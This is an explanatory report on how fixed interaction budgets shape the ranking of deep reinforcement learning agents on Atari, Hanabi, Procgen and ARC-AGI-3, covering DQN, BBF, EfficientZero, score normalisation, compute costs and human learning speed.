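# Sample-limited evaluation of deep reinforcement learning agents in games: how fixed interaction budgets change the rankings of algorithms

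## How game-playing agents learn and how their scores are compared

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trying actions and collecting rewards. Deep reinforcement learning does this with neural networks, and video games are one of its standard tests. Researchers compare algorithms by letting each one play for a fixed number of decisions, called the interaction budget, and ranking their scores. Budgets range across studies from about two hours of play per game to several weeks, and the algorithm that ranks first with a small budget can rank lower with a large one.

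### Agents, rewards and Q-learning

The learning program is the agent and the game is its environment. At each environment step, the agent receives a state, picks an action, and gets a reward and the next state. In an Atari game, the state is what the screen shows, the actions are moving the joystick and pressing the fire button, and the reward is the change in the game score. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or a probability for each action.

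The agent looks for the policy with the highest return, the sum of future rewards. Most algorithms discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ slightly below 1 for each step of delay. In an example from the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away, so the agent does slightly better by taking the shorter route.

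Many of the Atari algorithms descend from Q-learning, a method that dates from 1989. For every state s and action a it keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return the agent can expect if it takes a now and acts as well as possible afterwards. When the agent takes action a, receives reward r and lands in state s′, the algorithm corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

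The maximum is over all actions a′ available in s′, and the target is the reward plus the discounted maximum. The term in brackets is the temporal-difference error, the difference between the target and the old estimate. The learning rate α sets the fraction of this error that one update removes.

A corridor of three states with a reward of 1 at the far end illustrates the rule. All estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9 and α is 1. The first walk changes only the last state's estimate, to 1, because every estimate ahead of the earlier states was still 0 when the agent passed. The second walk raises the middle state to 0.9, and the third raises the first state to 0.81. Learning three states takes three walks, which helps explain why the plain method needs so much play.

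An agent that always took the action with the highest estimate would never find out whether it had misjudged the others. The usual remedy is an ε-greedy policy, under which the agent acts at random with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action it rates best. Q-learning can learn despite these random actions, and can also learn from records of earlier play, because its target uses the best next action whatever the agent actually does next.

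### DQN

A table with one entry for every possible screen would be impractically large. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) replaced the table with a neural network, the deep Q-network (DQN). The network takes four recent screen images, each reduced to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and outputs one Q-value for each legal action. It uses several images because a single one does not show which way a ball is moving. After 10 million frames of training per game, with the same network architecture and hyperparameters (settings chosen before training) on seven games, DQN beat all earlier methods on six and a human expert on three.

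DQN stores each step, as a record of state, action, reward and next state, in a replay buffer that holds the most recent million. Each update uses a random batch of 32 records, so the agent can learn from one step many times. Random batches also mix old play with new, which helps because consecutive screens are nearly identical and make poor training data. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* reports that performance deteriorated severely when the researchers switched the buffer off.

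A further difficulty is that the target depends on the very network under training, so each correction moves the target as well, and the estimates can run away. The better-known 2015 version of DQN computes the target with a target network, a frozen copy that the algorithm refreshes only now and then. Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017), in *Rainbow*, write the error that DQN minimises as follows, with θ for the weights under training and θ⁻ for the frozen copy:

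( r + γ · max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻) − Q(s, a; θ) )²

### Model-free and model-based agents

DQN is model-free, meaning that it learns the values of actions without learning to predict what the game will do next. A model-based agent learns to predict the next state and the reward, then uses those predictions to plan. The advantage is that it can plan without using environment steps. Theorists sometimes distinguish the two by memory instead: *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts an algorithm as model-free if it needs substantially less storage than a full model of the environment would.

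EfficientZero (2021) is the model-based agent that appears most often in comparisons at small budgets. It learns a compressed model of the game and searches ahead in it to choose each action. In *Bigger, Better, Faster*, Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023) set out to match EfficientZero without a model. The scores worked through below are those of their agent, BBF.

BBF gets much of its strength from a high replay ratio, the number of learning updates per environment step. DQN makes one update every four steps, a ratio of 0.25, while BBF's main configuration makes eight updates per step. Over 100,000 steps, DQN makes 25,000 updates and BBF makes 800,000. The ratio is an imperfect measure of how much an agent reuses its data, because batch sizes differ. EfficientZero has a ratio of only 1.2, but Schwarzer and colleagues point out that its batches are eight times larger than BBF's,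 which makes the two roughly comparable.

### The algorithms that recur

Most of the value-based algorithms in the rankings, those that learn Q-values, are DQN with one or more changes.

- Double DQN picks the next action with the network under training but takes that action's value from the target network. The maximum in DQN's target favours whichever estimates happen to be too high, an effect that *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) demonstrated on Atari games; *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes the remedy as partial.
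- Dueling networks estimate the value of the state and the advantage of each action separately, then add them up. This helps when many actions are worth nearly the same.
- C51 learns a distribution of returns where DQN learns only the average. It spreads probability over 51 fixed values.
- QR-DQN also learns a distribution, but describes it by quantiles, the levels below which the return falls with given probabilities.
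- IQN, which Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, groups with QR-DQN as a quantile method, takes the probability as an input, so that one network can produce any quantile.
- Rainbow combines double Q-learning, dueling networks and C51's distribution with three more ideas: replay that favours steps with large errors, targets that add up several rewards before relying on an estimate, and noise inside the network in place of ε-greedy exploration.

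Two papers that both report a score for Rainbow may have run different agents. The widely used software package *Dopamine* (Castro, Moitra and colleagues, 2018) implements a simplified version of Rainbow without double Q-learning, dueling networks or noise.

### The games and the human-normalised score

Nearly all of these comparisons use the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), which lets learning programs play dozens of Atari 2600 games. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) gives three reasons for its popularity: the games vary a lot, people find them hard and interesting, and their designers had no stake in AI research. An episode runs from a fresh start to the natural end of the game, often the loss of the last life, and its score is the undiscounted sum of rewards.

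The game score is an imperfect measure. Machado and colleagues note that in some games an agent can collect points by circling through small rewards while ignoring what a human player would consider the goal. The original ALE was also fully deterministic, so an agent could do well by memorising one good sequence of moves. Machado and colleagues therefore introduced sticky actions, where the game repeats the agent's previous action with probability 0.25. Many agents also do not train on the score itself. During training, DQN turned every gain into +1 and every loss into −1. This made one learning rate workable across games, but it left DQN unable to tell a large reward from a small one.

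Raw scores from different games cannot go into one average, because a good score is about 15 in Pong and tens of thousands in Hero. Researchers rescale them:

human-normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

Random play scores 0 and the human reference player scores 1. Google Research multiplies these scores by 100 and reports them as percentages. After 100,000 environment steps, BBF's scores in two of the games work out as follows.

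| Game | Random | Human | BBF | Calculation | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 227.8 | 7127.7 | 1173.2 | 945.4 / 6899.9 | 0.14 |
| Assault | 222.4 | 742.0 | 2098.5 | 1876.1 / 519.6 | 3.61 |

BBF's raw score in Assault is less than twice its raw score in Alien, but its normalised score is about 26 times as high. The difference comes mostly from the denominator, the human player's score minus the score of random play, which is nearly 7,000 points in Alien and only 520 in Assault. Each raw point in Assault therefore adds far more to the normalised score. A normalised score of 1 matches the reference player, a professional games tester with about two hours of practice, and not the best a person can do.

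### Mean, median and interquartile mean

A table of 26 or 57 normalised scores is still hard to compare with another such table, so papers condense each into a single number. Suppose an agent has these scores in eight games, with one run per game:

0.0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 1.2, 1.5, 20.0

The mean is 24.0 / 8 = 3.0, a level only one game reaches. If the top score alone doubled from 20 to 40, the mean would rise to 5.5. The median is 0.5, the midpoint of the two middle scores. It would not change if the top score doubled or if the three lowest scores were all 0.

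In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) recommended the interquartile mean (IQM) as a compromise between the mean and the median. It drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest, here (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 1.2) / 4 = 0.6. When each game has several runs, the usual median first averages the runs of each game and then takes the middle game, while the IQM pools the runs of all games before dropping any scores. Schwarzer and colleagues ran BBF 50 times on each of 26 games, so its IQM is the average of the middle 650 of 1,300 scores.

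Outliers of this kind are common in real results. In Breakout, random play scores 1.7, the human 30.5 and BBF 370.6, which gives BBF a normalised score of 12.8. Breakout alone contributes 0.49 to BBF's mean of 2.25 over 26 games. The choice of average can also decide which agent comes first. BBF beats EfficientZero on the mean (2.25 against 1.95) and narrowly on the IQM (1.045 against 1.020), but loses on the median (0.92 against 1.12). EfficientZero's figures rest on only three runs per game, so some of these gaps may be due to chance, which confidence intervals are meant to show.

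Average scores also depend on the set of games, so an average over one set is a poor guide to an average over another. Atari 100k, the benchmark behind these numbers, uses 26 games. Hessel and colleagues tested Rainbow on 57 games. Schwarzer and colleagues tested BBF on 29 additional games and found them significantly harder than the 26.

### Two learning curves

All the averages above describe an agent only at the moment its budget runs out. A learning curve plots the score against the environment steps taken so far. According to Machado and colleagues, it shows how quickly the agent learns, the highest level it reaches, how stable it is, and whether it would probably improve with more play. They concede that nobody can take in 60 curves at once, which is one reason papers use summary numbers.

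Two invented agents, A and B, have normalised scores of t / (t + 0.1) and 4t / (t + 1.3) after t million environment steps. A learns fast and levels off near 1, while B starts more slowly but levels off near 4.

| Environment steps | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 300,000 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 million | 0.91 | 1.74 |
| 50 million | 1.00 | 3.90 |

The curves cross at 300,000 steps. A study that stopped at 100,000 steps would find A far better, while one that ran to the customary 50 million steps (200 million frames) would find B nearly four times as good. Both would be right, because which agent is better depends on the interaction budget. More runs or a better averaging method would not make the two studies agree.

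## What an interaction budget counts and what it leaves out

An interaction budget counts only the environment steps an agent takes in the real game while it learns. It excludes the steps a model-based agent takes inside its learned model of the game and the test episodes researchers run afterwards to measure the score. Papers also use "budget" for other quantities, and the differences matter when comparing results.

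An interaction budget does not count learning updates. DQN's usual 50 million steps are 500 times BBF's 100,000, but its 12.5 million updates are only about 16 times BBF's 800,000. Even for a single agent, updates need not increase in proportion to steps. Schwarzer and colleagues also trained BBF for 1 million steps at a replay ratio of 2, which gave it ten times as much data as the standard run at a ratio of 8 for only 2.5 times the computation. The budget also leaves out computing time, which rises with the size of the network and the batch as well as the number of updates.

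A limit on the length of a test episode is different from a limit on training interactions. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, compared language-model agents before and after reinforcement learning. Their budget T is the maximum number of turns an agent may take in one attempt at a task after training. The trained agents clearly beat the base models when T was large, but when T was small their advantage shrank, and on some tasks it reversed.

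This resembles two learning curves crossing, but the cause is different. The trained agents were better mainly at recovering from mistakes. In FrozenLake, a small grid game, they chose the better action in 65.7% of states that followed a deliberately inserted error, against 42.8% in a general sample of states. An agent needs turns to recover, and a small T allows few. The result is unrelated to how much experience an agent needs to learn.

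### Steps, frames and hours of play

Atari games run at 60 frames a second, and an agent usually makes one decision every four frames. A budget of 100,000 steps is therefore 400,000 frames, or about 111 minutes of play.

| Environment steps | Frames | Playing time |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 400,000 | 111 minutes |
| 1 million | 4 million | 18.5 hours |
| 10 million | 40 million | 7.7 days |
| 50 million | 200 million | 38.6 days |

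The last row allows 500 times as much play as the first. This is hard to see from their usual names because "100k" counts steps and "200M" counts frames.

Specialists also make mistakes when reporting frames and actions. In a footnote to *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning*, Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues (2024) complain of "frustratingly confusing nomenclature" and then give 200 million frames as 500,000 actions instead of 50 million. At 500,000 actions, the 200-million-frame benchmark would allow only five times as much play as Atari 100k. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) correctly equates 400,000 frames with 100,000 interactions, but elsewhere calls the same quantity 400,000 "environment steps".

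Budgets given in hours can also be confusing. Schwarzer and colleagues write that BBF in two hours roughly matches DQN at 256 hours, and also that it matches DQN trained on 500 times more data. At 60 frames a second, 256 hours is only about 138 times BBF's playing time. The two statements may refer to different points on DQN's learning curve, but they conflict if both refer to its full training.

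Converting between steps and frames also requires knowing how long the agent holds each action. In *Optimistic Policy Regularization*, Pham, Vaze and Chin (2026) trained an agent for 10 million decisions and compared it with baselines that had 200 million frames. They describe this as five times fewer decisions at a similar number of frames. At four frames per decision, 10 million decisions would cover only 40 million frames, so each of their decisions must have lasted four or five times as long as usual. Their agent's budget was therefore much smaller in decisions but similar in frames. Machado and colleagues recommend taking skipped frames into account when measuring training data, because the time scale on which an agent acts is itself a design choice.

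### Why not count episodes?

The first ALE benchmarks trained every agent for a fixed number of episodes. Machado and colleagues object that episodes differ in length from game to game, and that in many games they get longer as the agent improves. Over 1,000 episodes, an agent that survives for 500 steps on average collects 500,000 steps of experience, while a better one that survives for 2,000 collects 2 million. An agent that learns a good policy early gets more data to learn from, which can exaggerate its lead.

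A fixed number of frames removes this advantage, but the limit may fall in the middle of an episode. In their 2015 work on DQN, Mnih and colleagues stopped immediately when this happened. Machado and colleagues prefer to let the episode finish, which adds a negligible number of frames.

### Data is limited, computation is not

Simulated Policy Learning (SimPLe) does a lot of computation on a small data budget. Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Model Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari*, designed it to learn from about 100,000 real steps. It alternates between playing the real game, training a network to predict the next screen and the reward, and practising inside that network. It practises using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a model-free algorithm that adjusts the policy directly and discards each batch of play after a few updates.

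SimPLe collects 6,400 real steps before the first round and another 6,400 in each of 15 rounds, for a total of 102,400. The agent also practices for 800,000 simulated steps in each of 12 rounds, twice as many in two others, and three times as many in the last. This adds up to 15.2 million simulated steps, or about 148 for every real one.

The simulated steps are also slower than the real ones. Kaiser and colleagues put the time for one simulated frame at about 32 milliseconds and for one step of the Atari emulator at about 0.4. At those speeds, 15.2 million simulated steps take about 135 hours, while the emulator would run the same number in under two. SimPLe saves data that takes little time to collect in Atari, so the saving has practical value only where real interaction is slow, costly or risky.

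More computation also raised SimPLe's score with the data held fixed. Its best results came from training the prediction network five times longer, which took too much computation for Kaiser and colleagues to do in most of their other experiments. Researchers have since improved Rainbow's score at 100,000 steps partly by making more updates per step, although a very large number of updates per step can hurt performance. A score at a fixed interaction budget therefore reflects computation as well as the algorithm.

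### What the agents cost to run

Schwarzer and colleagues compared how much computation four agents use on Atari 100k. EfficientZero and BBF appear in the scores above. IRIS is a model-based agent that learns by playing within a Transformer network's predictions of the game. SR-SPR, the model-free agent that BBF builds on, is shown at its highest replay ratio, 16. The GPU-hours below are each agent's running time multiplied by the fraction or number of GPUs used.

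| Agent | Time per run | Hardware | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero | 8.5 hours | 4 GPUs, about 512 CPU cores | 34 |
| IRIS | 1 week | half an A100 GPU | 84 |
| SR-SPR | about 24 hours | a quarter of an A100 GPU, 1 CPU | 6 |
| BBF | 10 hours | half an A100 GPU, 1 CPU | 5 |

EfficientZero has the shortest running time, but only because it runs on far more hardware. BBF needs about a seventh of EfficientZero's GPU-hours and a tiny fraction of its processor cores. The comparison is approximate because Schwarzer and colleagues do not name EfficientZero's GPU type in this passage.

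Later model-based agents vary just as widely in GPU time. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) reports that reproducing DreamerV3 takes 4 to 4.5 hours per game on one RTX 3090 GPU, while DIAMOND takes 145 to 150 hours. A single DIAMOND run on each of the 26 games would take that GPU about 160 days. These figures depend heavily on the set-up. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* reports 75 hours for DIAMOND on Breakout with the same type of GPU, which is about half as long. It reports 17 hours for its own agent, EMERALD.

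That paper also compares EMERALD only with model-based agents that do not search ahead before each move, although it names EfficientZero V2 as the best agent on the benchmark. An interaction budget does not limit such search, however much computation it uses.

### Would a cap on computation change the rankings?

The reported compute use suggests that limiting compute would change the rankings. With a limit of 10 GPU-hours per run, BBF and SR-SPR would qualify unchanged, but EfficientZero and IRIS would exceed the cap. EfficientZero's lead over BBF in median score would therefore disappear. A smaller version of EfficientZero might still do well, but we can't tell how well from its published score.

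Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, studied the trade between data and computation directly. They found that the data D needed to reach a given score falls in a predictable way as the replay ratio σ rises:

D(σ) ≈ D_min + (β / σ)^α

D_min is the least data the agent needs, however many updates it makes, and α and β are constants fitted to the task. Total computation is proportional to the product of the network size, the batch size, σ and D(σ). As D approaches D_min, raising σ saves less and less data, while the number of updates keeps growing. Rybkin and colleagues then combine computation and data into a single total, C + δD, where C is computation and δ is the weight given to data relative to computation.

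To see why the relative weight of interactions and computation matters, suppose that D_min and β are both 100,000, α is 1, and computation is measured in updates.

| Replay ratio | Steps needed | Updates | Total cost, δ = 1 | Total cost, δ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200,000 | 200,000 | 400,000 | 2,200,000 |
| 2 | 150,000 | 300,000 | 450,000 | 1,800,000 |
| 4 | 125,000 | 500,000 | 625,000 | 1,750,000 |
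| 8 | 112,500 | 900,000 | 1,012,500 | 2,025,000 |

A replay ratio of 1 is best if a step counts the same as an update, and a ratio of 4 is best if a step counts as much as ten updates. A benchmark that limits only steps would favour 8, because it doesn't count computation.

Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, considered network size as well as replay ratio. For a given amount of computation, increasing both together required the least data to reach the target score. Increasing only the replay ratio took 26% more data on average, and increasing only the network size took 11% more. They also point out that extra updates must run one after another, whereas a larger network mostly adds work that a GPU can do in parallel. A cap on running time would therefore penalise a high replay ratio more than a cap on total arithmetic would.

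Both studies used simulated control tasks, mostly robots and other jointed bodies, rather than games, and Fu and colleagues leave visual domains to future work. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026), which plots scores against running time, has the same limitation. In its tests, PPO often reached strong performance before SAC and TD-MPC2, which are more sample-efficient, because PPO collected experience from 2,048 copies of the task at once. SAC and TD-MPC2 ran in their default configurations, so part of PPO's lead may come from the set-up.

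The evidence from Atari is thinner and mixed. In *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow*, Clark, Evers and Hare (2025) write that agents combining a replay buffer with a recurrent network (a kind of memory) reach top scores, but that researchers often avoid them because they need so much computation. Clark and colleagues judge their own agent partly by whether it can finish 200 million frames on one desktop computer within a day. *Deep SPI* (2025) reports that a PPO run on Atari takes about 17 minutes, and cites roughly 40 hours for SAC on the same number of frames, though on a different GPU.

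*Greener Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared standard algorithms, including DQN, TRPO and a version of PPO with memory, on ten Atari games and found that the more sample-efficient ones also trained faster and used less energy. The likely explanation is that an algorithm that learns more from each update saves both data and time, while one that simply makes more updates saves data but takes longer. Most of the leading agents on Atari 100k rely at least partly on extra computation, so a cap on both interaction and computation would probably change their ranking, but testing this directly would require retuning each agent to the cap.

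### Pretraining and other uncounted resources

An interaction budget does not count knowledge that an agent brings from outside the game. Clark and colleagues gave an Atari agent a memory of past screens by passing them through ResNet18, a network already trained to classify images. Their 200 million frames do not include any of those training images. The outside data made some difference, since pretrained networks worked better than simply shrinking the screens, but probably a small one, since processing the screens with the agent's own network did only slightly worse.

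The uncounted share is far larger for language models. *TextAtari* (2025) evaluates models such as LLaMA3.1-8B on 23 Atari games described in text. Despite the "100K Frames" in its full title, it has little in common with Atari 100k. A language model that plays without further training has an interaction budget of zero, but it has already learned from an enormous body of text, which may well include descriptions of the games. The evaluation also took about 820,000 minutes (nearly 13,700 hours) on A100 GPUs, while one BBF run on each of the 26 games of Atari 100k would take about 130 hours.

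The human reference player has a similar advantage. A person's two hours of practice is close to an untrained network's 111 minutes of play, but the person also has experience from outside the game. Kaiser and colleagues suggest that people learn Atari games quickly partly because they already know that balls roll and bullets destroy things.

Some papers disclose these resources. *JAXtari* (2026), which presents a fast reimplementation of Atari games, reports that all its agents trained from scratch and lists the GPU time of its experiments. The listed items add up to about 235 hours, but the estimated total is roughly 500, so more than half of the computation went into development runs that the paper does not report. Interaction budgets usually also leave out the steps that agents play while researchers tune hyperparameters.

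## How sample-limited regimes are defined and justified

Some researchers have based the interaction limit of a sample-limited regime on the learning curves of an existing agent, some have copied it from an earlier benchmark, and others have based it on human play or on the compute they had available.

### The two regimes of Hanabi

*The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) defines a sample-limited regime and an unlimited regime for Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which two to five players see each other's cards but not their own and may give only a few hints. In the sample-limited regime, an agent may take at most 100 million environment steps, where every turn by any player counts as a step. The unlimited regime restricts neither time nor computation and is meant for work on asymptotic performance.

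Bard and colleagues chose a limit of 100 million steps based on Rainbow's learning curves, so that the best agents of the day could still reach "a decent score". They also encouraged researchers to show good results with far fewer steps, closer to the number a human team would play.

A limit of 100 million steps in Hanabi is generous compared with Atari, where the usual high-data regime is 50 million. Grooten, Poot and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked?* that a game of Hanabi lasts at most 89 turns, so 100 million steps cover at least 1.1 million games. "Sample-limited" therefore means limited relative to what researchers normally use for that game, and budgets described this way can differ by a factor of a thousand.

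In the unlimited regime, Bard and colleagues trained ACHA, an agent that adjusts its policy directly, for 20 billion steps. With two players it averaged 22.73 points, against 20.64 for Rainbow, which was trained in the sample-limited regime for 100 million steps. We can't tell from these scores which agent would win on an equal budget. *Theory of Mind for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Hanabi* (Fuchs, Chadwick and colleagues, 2021) later applied the 100-million-step limit to both plain Rainbow and a version that estimates its teammates' beliefs.

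### Atari 100k

Atari 100k comes from SimPLe. Kaiser and colleagues trained their agent for 102,400 steps on each of 26 games, a budget that later papers round to 100,000. They contrasted these two hours of play with the several weeks that the best model-free algorithms needed and the minutes that people need to learn such games. SimPLe's results did not single out this budget, since the agent did almost as well with 50,000 steps.

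Schwarzer and colleagues later justified the limit more specifically by noting that it roughly equals the practice time of the professional games tester whose scores serve as the human reference.

### Limits in other games

Procgen is a set of 16 games that generate new levels at random, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising one level. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) train agents on it for 200 million steps. They call the number arbitrary and say it follows the precedent of Atari. But the Atari figure counts frames, so if one Procgen step is one decision, as "step" usually implies, Procgen allows four times as many decisions as Atari.

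Cobbe and colleagues also had a practical reason for their budget of 200 million steps per game. Training PPO for that long takes about 24 GPU-hours, which they consider reasonable. For researchers with less computing power, they offer an easy mode with 25 million steps, which takes about 3 GPU-hours.

A competition on the same games at NeurIPS 2020, a machine-learning conference, allowed 8 million steps. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021) explains that the organisers took this number from the MineRL competition, which is based on the game Minecraft. They thought MineRL had shown that entrants could do well under such a limit. MineRL's results are evidence that 8 million steps are enough for Minecraft tasks, but only weak evidence that this is enough for 16 unrelated games.

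### Scoring every action: ARC-AGI-3

A cap treats an agent that succeeds early and one that succeeds at the last moment alike. ARC-AGI-3, a 2026 benchmark of small puzzle games, scores the number of actions instead. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, describes games that come without instructions or a stated goal, so the player has to discover the rules by acting. If a person needs h actions to finish a level and the agent needs a, the agent's score for that level is

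S = min(1.15, h / a)²

An agent that takes 20 actions where the person took 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. The foundation stops an agent once it has used five times the human median on a level. By then it would score only about 4%, and running the strongest models for longer would add to a cost of tens of thousands of dollars.

According to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025), an earlier preview of ARC-AGI-3 had a looser rule that ranked agents by levels completed and used the action count only to break ties. Each run had eight hours at ten steps a second, shared among three games, or at most 96,000 steps per game. This is close to the Atari 100k budget, although it follows from a limit on running time.

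| Benchmark | Limit per game | Where the limit came from |
|---|---|---|
| Hanabi, sample-limited | 100 million steps | Rainbow's learning curves |
| Atari 100k | 100,000 steps | About two hours of play |
| Procgen, hard | 200 million steps | Atari precedent and GPU time |
| Procgen, easy | 25 million steps | GPU time |
| Procgen competition, 2020 | 8 million steps | The MineRL competition |
| ARC-AGI-3 preview | 96,000 steps | Running time |
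| ARC-AGI-3 | 5 times the human median per level | Human play and cost |

Researchers justify such limits by arguing that real interaction is expensive, small interaction budgets make research affordable, a cap favours learning over brute-force search, and people need very little play to learn a game.

### Is interaction expensive?

Schwarzer and colleagues point to robotics and healthcare, where researchers cannot easily collect more experience. Robots wear out and can do damage, and treatment policies learn from patients. An algorithm that needs weeks of trial and error is impractical there, even if it eventually performs well.

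Hanabi, like Atari games, takes little compute to simulate. Bard and colleagues estimate that one turn takes about 0.1 milliseconds, so the game itself accounts for less than three hours of a 100-million-step run. Training Rainbow for that many steps took them about seven days on a GPU. They recommend Hanabi as a test for methods that need a lot of data, and defend the sample-limited regime because they consider sample efficiency an important goal in its own right.

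For games, the argument therefore holds only if the algorithms that learn fastest in a game where data is easy to collect also learn fastest where data is scarce. Schwarzer and colleagues expect many insights to transfer but accept that no single method will suit every problem. The argument also doesn't imply a particular interaction limit. A limit based on practical constraints would have to start from an application and how much interaction is feasible there, and none of the limits in the table was set this way.

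### Do small budgets make research affordable?

Training in the high-data regime takes a lot of computation. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) needed nearly a week of GPU time to train one agent on one game for 200 million frames, or about a year for all 61 of their games, so they ran most games only once. Schwarzer and colleagues could make 15 independent runs when they tested BBF's components on Atari 100k. They suggest that groups with little computing power use even fewer steps, since BBF at a replay ratio of 2 finishes 40,000 steps in an hour on half of an A100 GPU.

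The compute saved by a smaller interaction budget depends on how much computation the agent does per step. Cobbe and colleagues cut the number of steps by a factor of eight, and GPU time fell by the same factor because PPO did the same amount of computation per step in both cases. SimPLe and other agents built for small budgets do far more computation per step, so saving compute justifies a small budget only when the algorithm is fixed.

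Cost explains why a laboratory would choose a small interaction budget, but unlike the other reasons, it does not make the resulting ranking more informative. A researcher who cared only about performance after weeks of play would still want the long runs if money were not a constraint.

### Does a cap favour learning over brute search?

The ARC Prize Foundation states this argument most clearly. It regards a system that tries many options blindly as less intelligent than one that quickly works out how a game behaves and then plans. To limit the role of luck, it requires that a random player solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts. The opening levels are exempt because they serve as tutorials, and a random player occasionally solves them.

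The scoring rule greatly affected which systems looked good. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that StochasticGoose, which trained a neural network by reinforcement learning, was the best system in the preview at 12.58%. A budget of tens of thousands of steps allows that kind of trial and error, but a limit of five times the human median on each level allows very little of it.

But interaction is only one of the resources a system can use for search. ARC-AGI-3 does not count reasoning steps or tool calls as actions, so a system can consider thousands of possibilities before making a move, as EfficientZero can in Atari. A cap on interactions discourages blind trial and error in the real game but favors systems that can replace it with something else, such as computation.

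Knowledge supplied by the designer can also replace training experience. In five-player Hanabi, the hand-coded program WTFWThat averaged 24.89 points without any learning steps, while Rainbow reached 15.26 after 100 million. Similarly, on one ARC-AGI-3 game, the language model Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% unaided and 97.1% inside a harness, a program that researchers had written around the model after studying a few of the public games. On another game, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. The ARC Prize Foundation therefore excludes specially built harnesses from its official ranking and keeps most of its games private.

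A low interaction count is evidence of fast learning only if the agent's designers did not know the test games in advance. ARC-AGI-3 is built to meet this condition, whereas the 26 games of Atari 100k have been public from the start.

### How quickly do people learn?

People learn Atari games very quickly. In *Human Learning in Atari*, Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues (2017) recruited 127 people online, gave each a game they had never played, and told them only which keys they could use. The study used two games in which people outperform a fully trained Double DQN agent, Frostbite and Venture, and two in which the agent does better, Amidar and Stargunner. Within the first minute, people scored above random play. Within a few minutes, they passed the score that Double DQN reaches after 25 million frames, about 115 hours of play. In all games but Amidar, they reached the professional tester's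 level within 15 minutes.

This last result somewhat overstates how well the newcomers did, because Tsividis and colleagues plotted each player's best score so far, while the tester's reference score is an average over many episodes. A player's best score is usually higher than their average. The comparison with Double DQN is less sensitive to this difference because the gap in playing time is so large.

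*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) describes the same contrast in Frostbite, where the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. People grasp the basics after a few minutes, while DQN and its early successors needed hours of experience to reliably outperform random play.

Newer agents have closed much of this gap on average. After two hours of play, BBF's interquartile mean is slightly above the tester's level, but no agent has matched the tester on all 26 games without far more data. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) presents an agent that needed 390 million frames, or about 75 days of continuous play, to pass the tester in each of 57 games, whereas the tester had practiced for two hours. Agent57, an earlier agent, needed 78 billion frames, or about 41 years.

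### What people bring to a new game

The speed of human learning would justify a two-hour limit more directly if people and agents started with the same knowledge. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much people rely on prior knowledge. They built a simple platform game and a second version with the same structure but unfamiliar textures, so that a ladder no longer looked like a ladder. People took about 3,000 key presses to finish the original and about 6,500 to finish the second. A reinforcement learning agent with a bonus for exploring needed about 4 million for each version, because it had no prior knowledge of what either set of textures represented.

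Familiar pictures thus made people twice as fast in this game, but the agent was still about 600 times slower than people on the disguised version. Dubey and colleagues then made a larger game and hid one kind of cue at a time, testing each version on 120 new players.

| Version of the larger game | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes |
| Ladders need an unusual key sequence | 3.6 minutes |
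| Objects replaced by plain blocks | 4.3 minutes |
| Empty space filled with textures like those of platforms | 4.7 minutes |
| As above, and no two platforms look alike | 7.6 minutes |
| Real objects hidden among decoys | 7.7 minutes |
| All visual cues hidden | 20 minutes |

The general expectations that distinct objects are worth exploring and that similar-looking things behave alike mattered most. With every visual cue hidden, players moved almost at random and died 40 times on average, compared with 3.3 in the original. The 20-minute figure may understate the difficulty, because many players gave up before finishing and the researchers had to more than double the pay to keep others going. Players could still use some of what they already knew in this version, since objects fell downwards and the left key moved the figure left.

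Tsividis and colleagues blurred the birds, fish and crabs in Frostbite and found no significant change in first-episode scores (417 points against 356). The blurred shapes were still recognisable as separate objects, and the water, ice and igloo remained clear. The blurring kept players from using their knowledge of particular animals but left intact the general expectations that Dubey and colleagues found most important. On that reading, the two studies are compatible, although they first seem to disagree.

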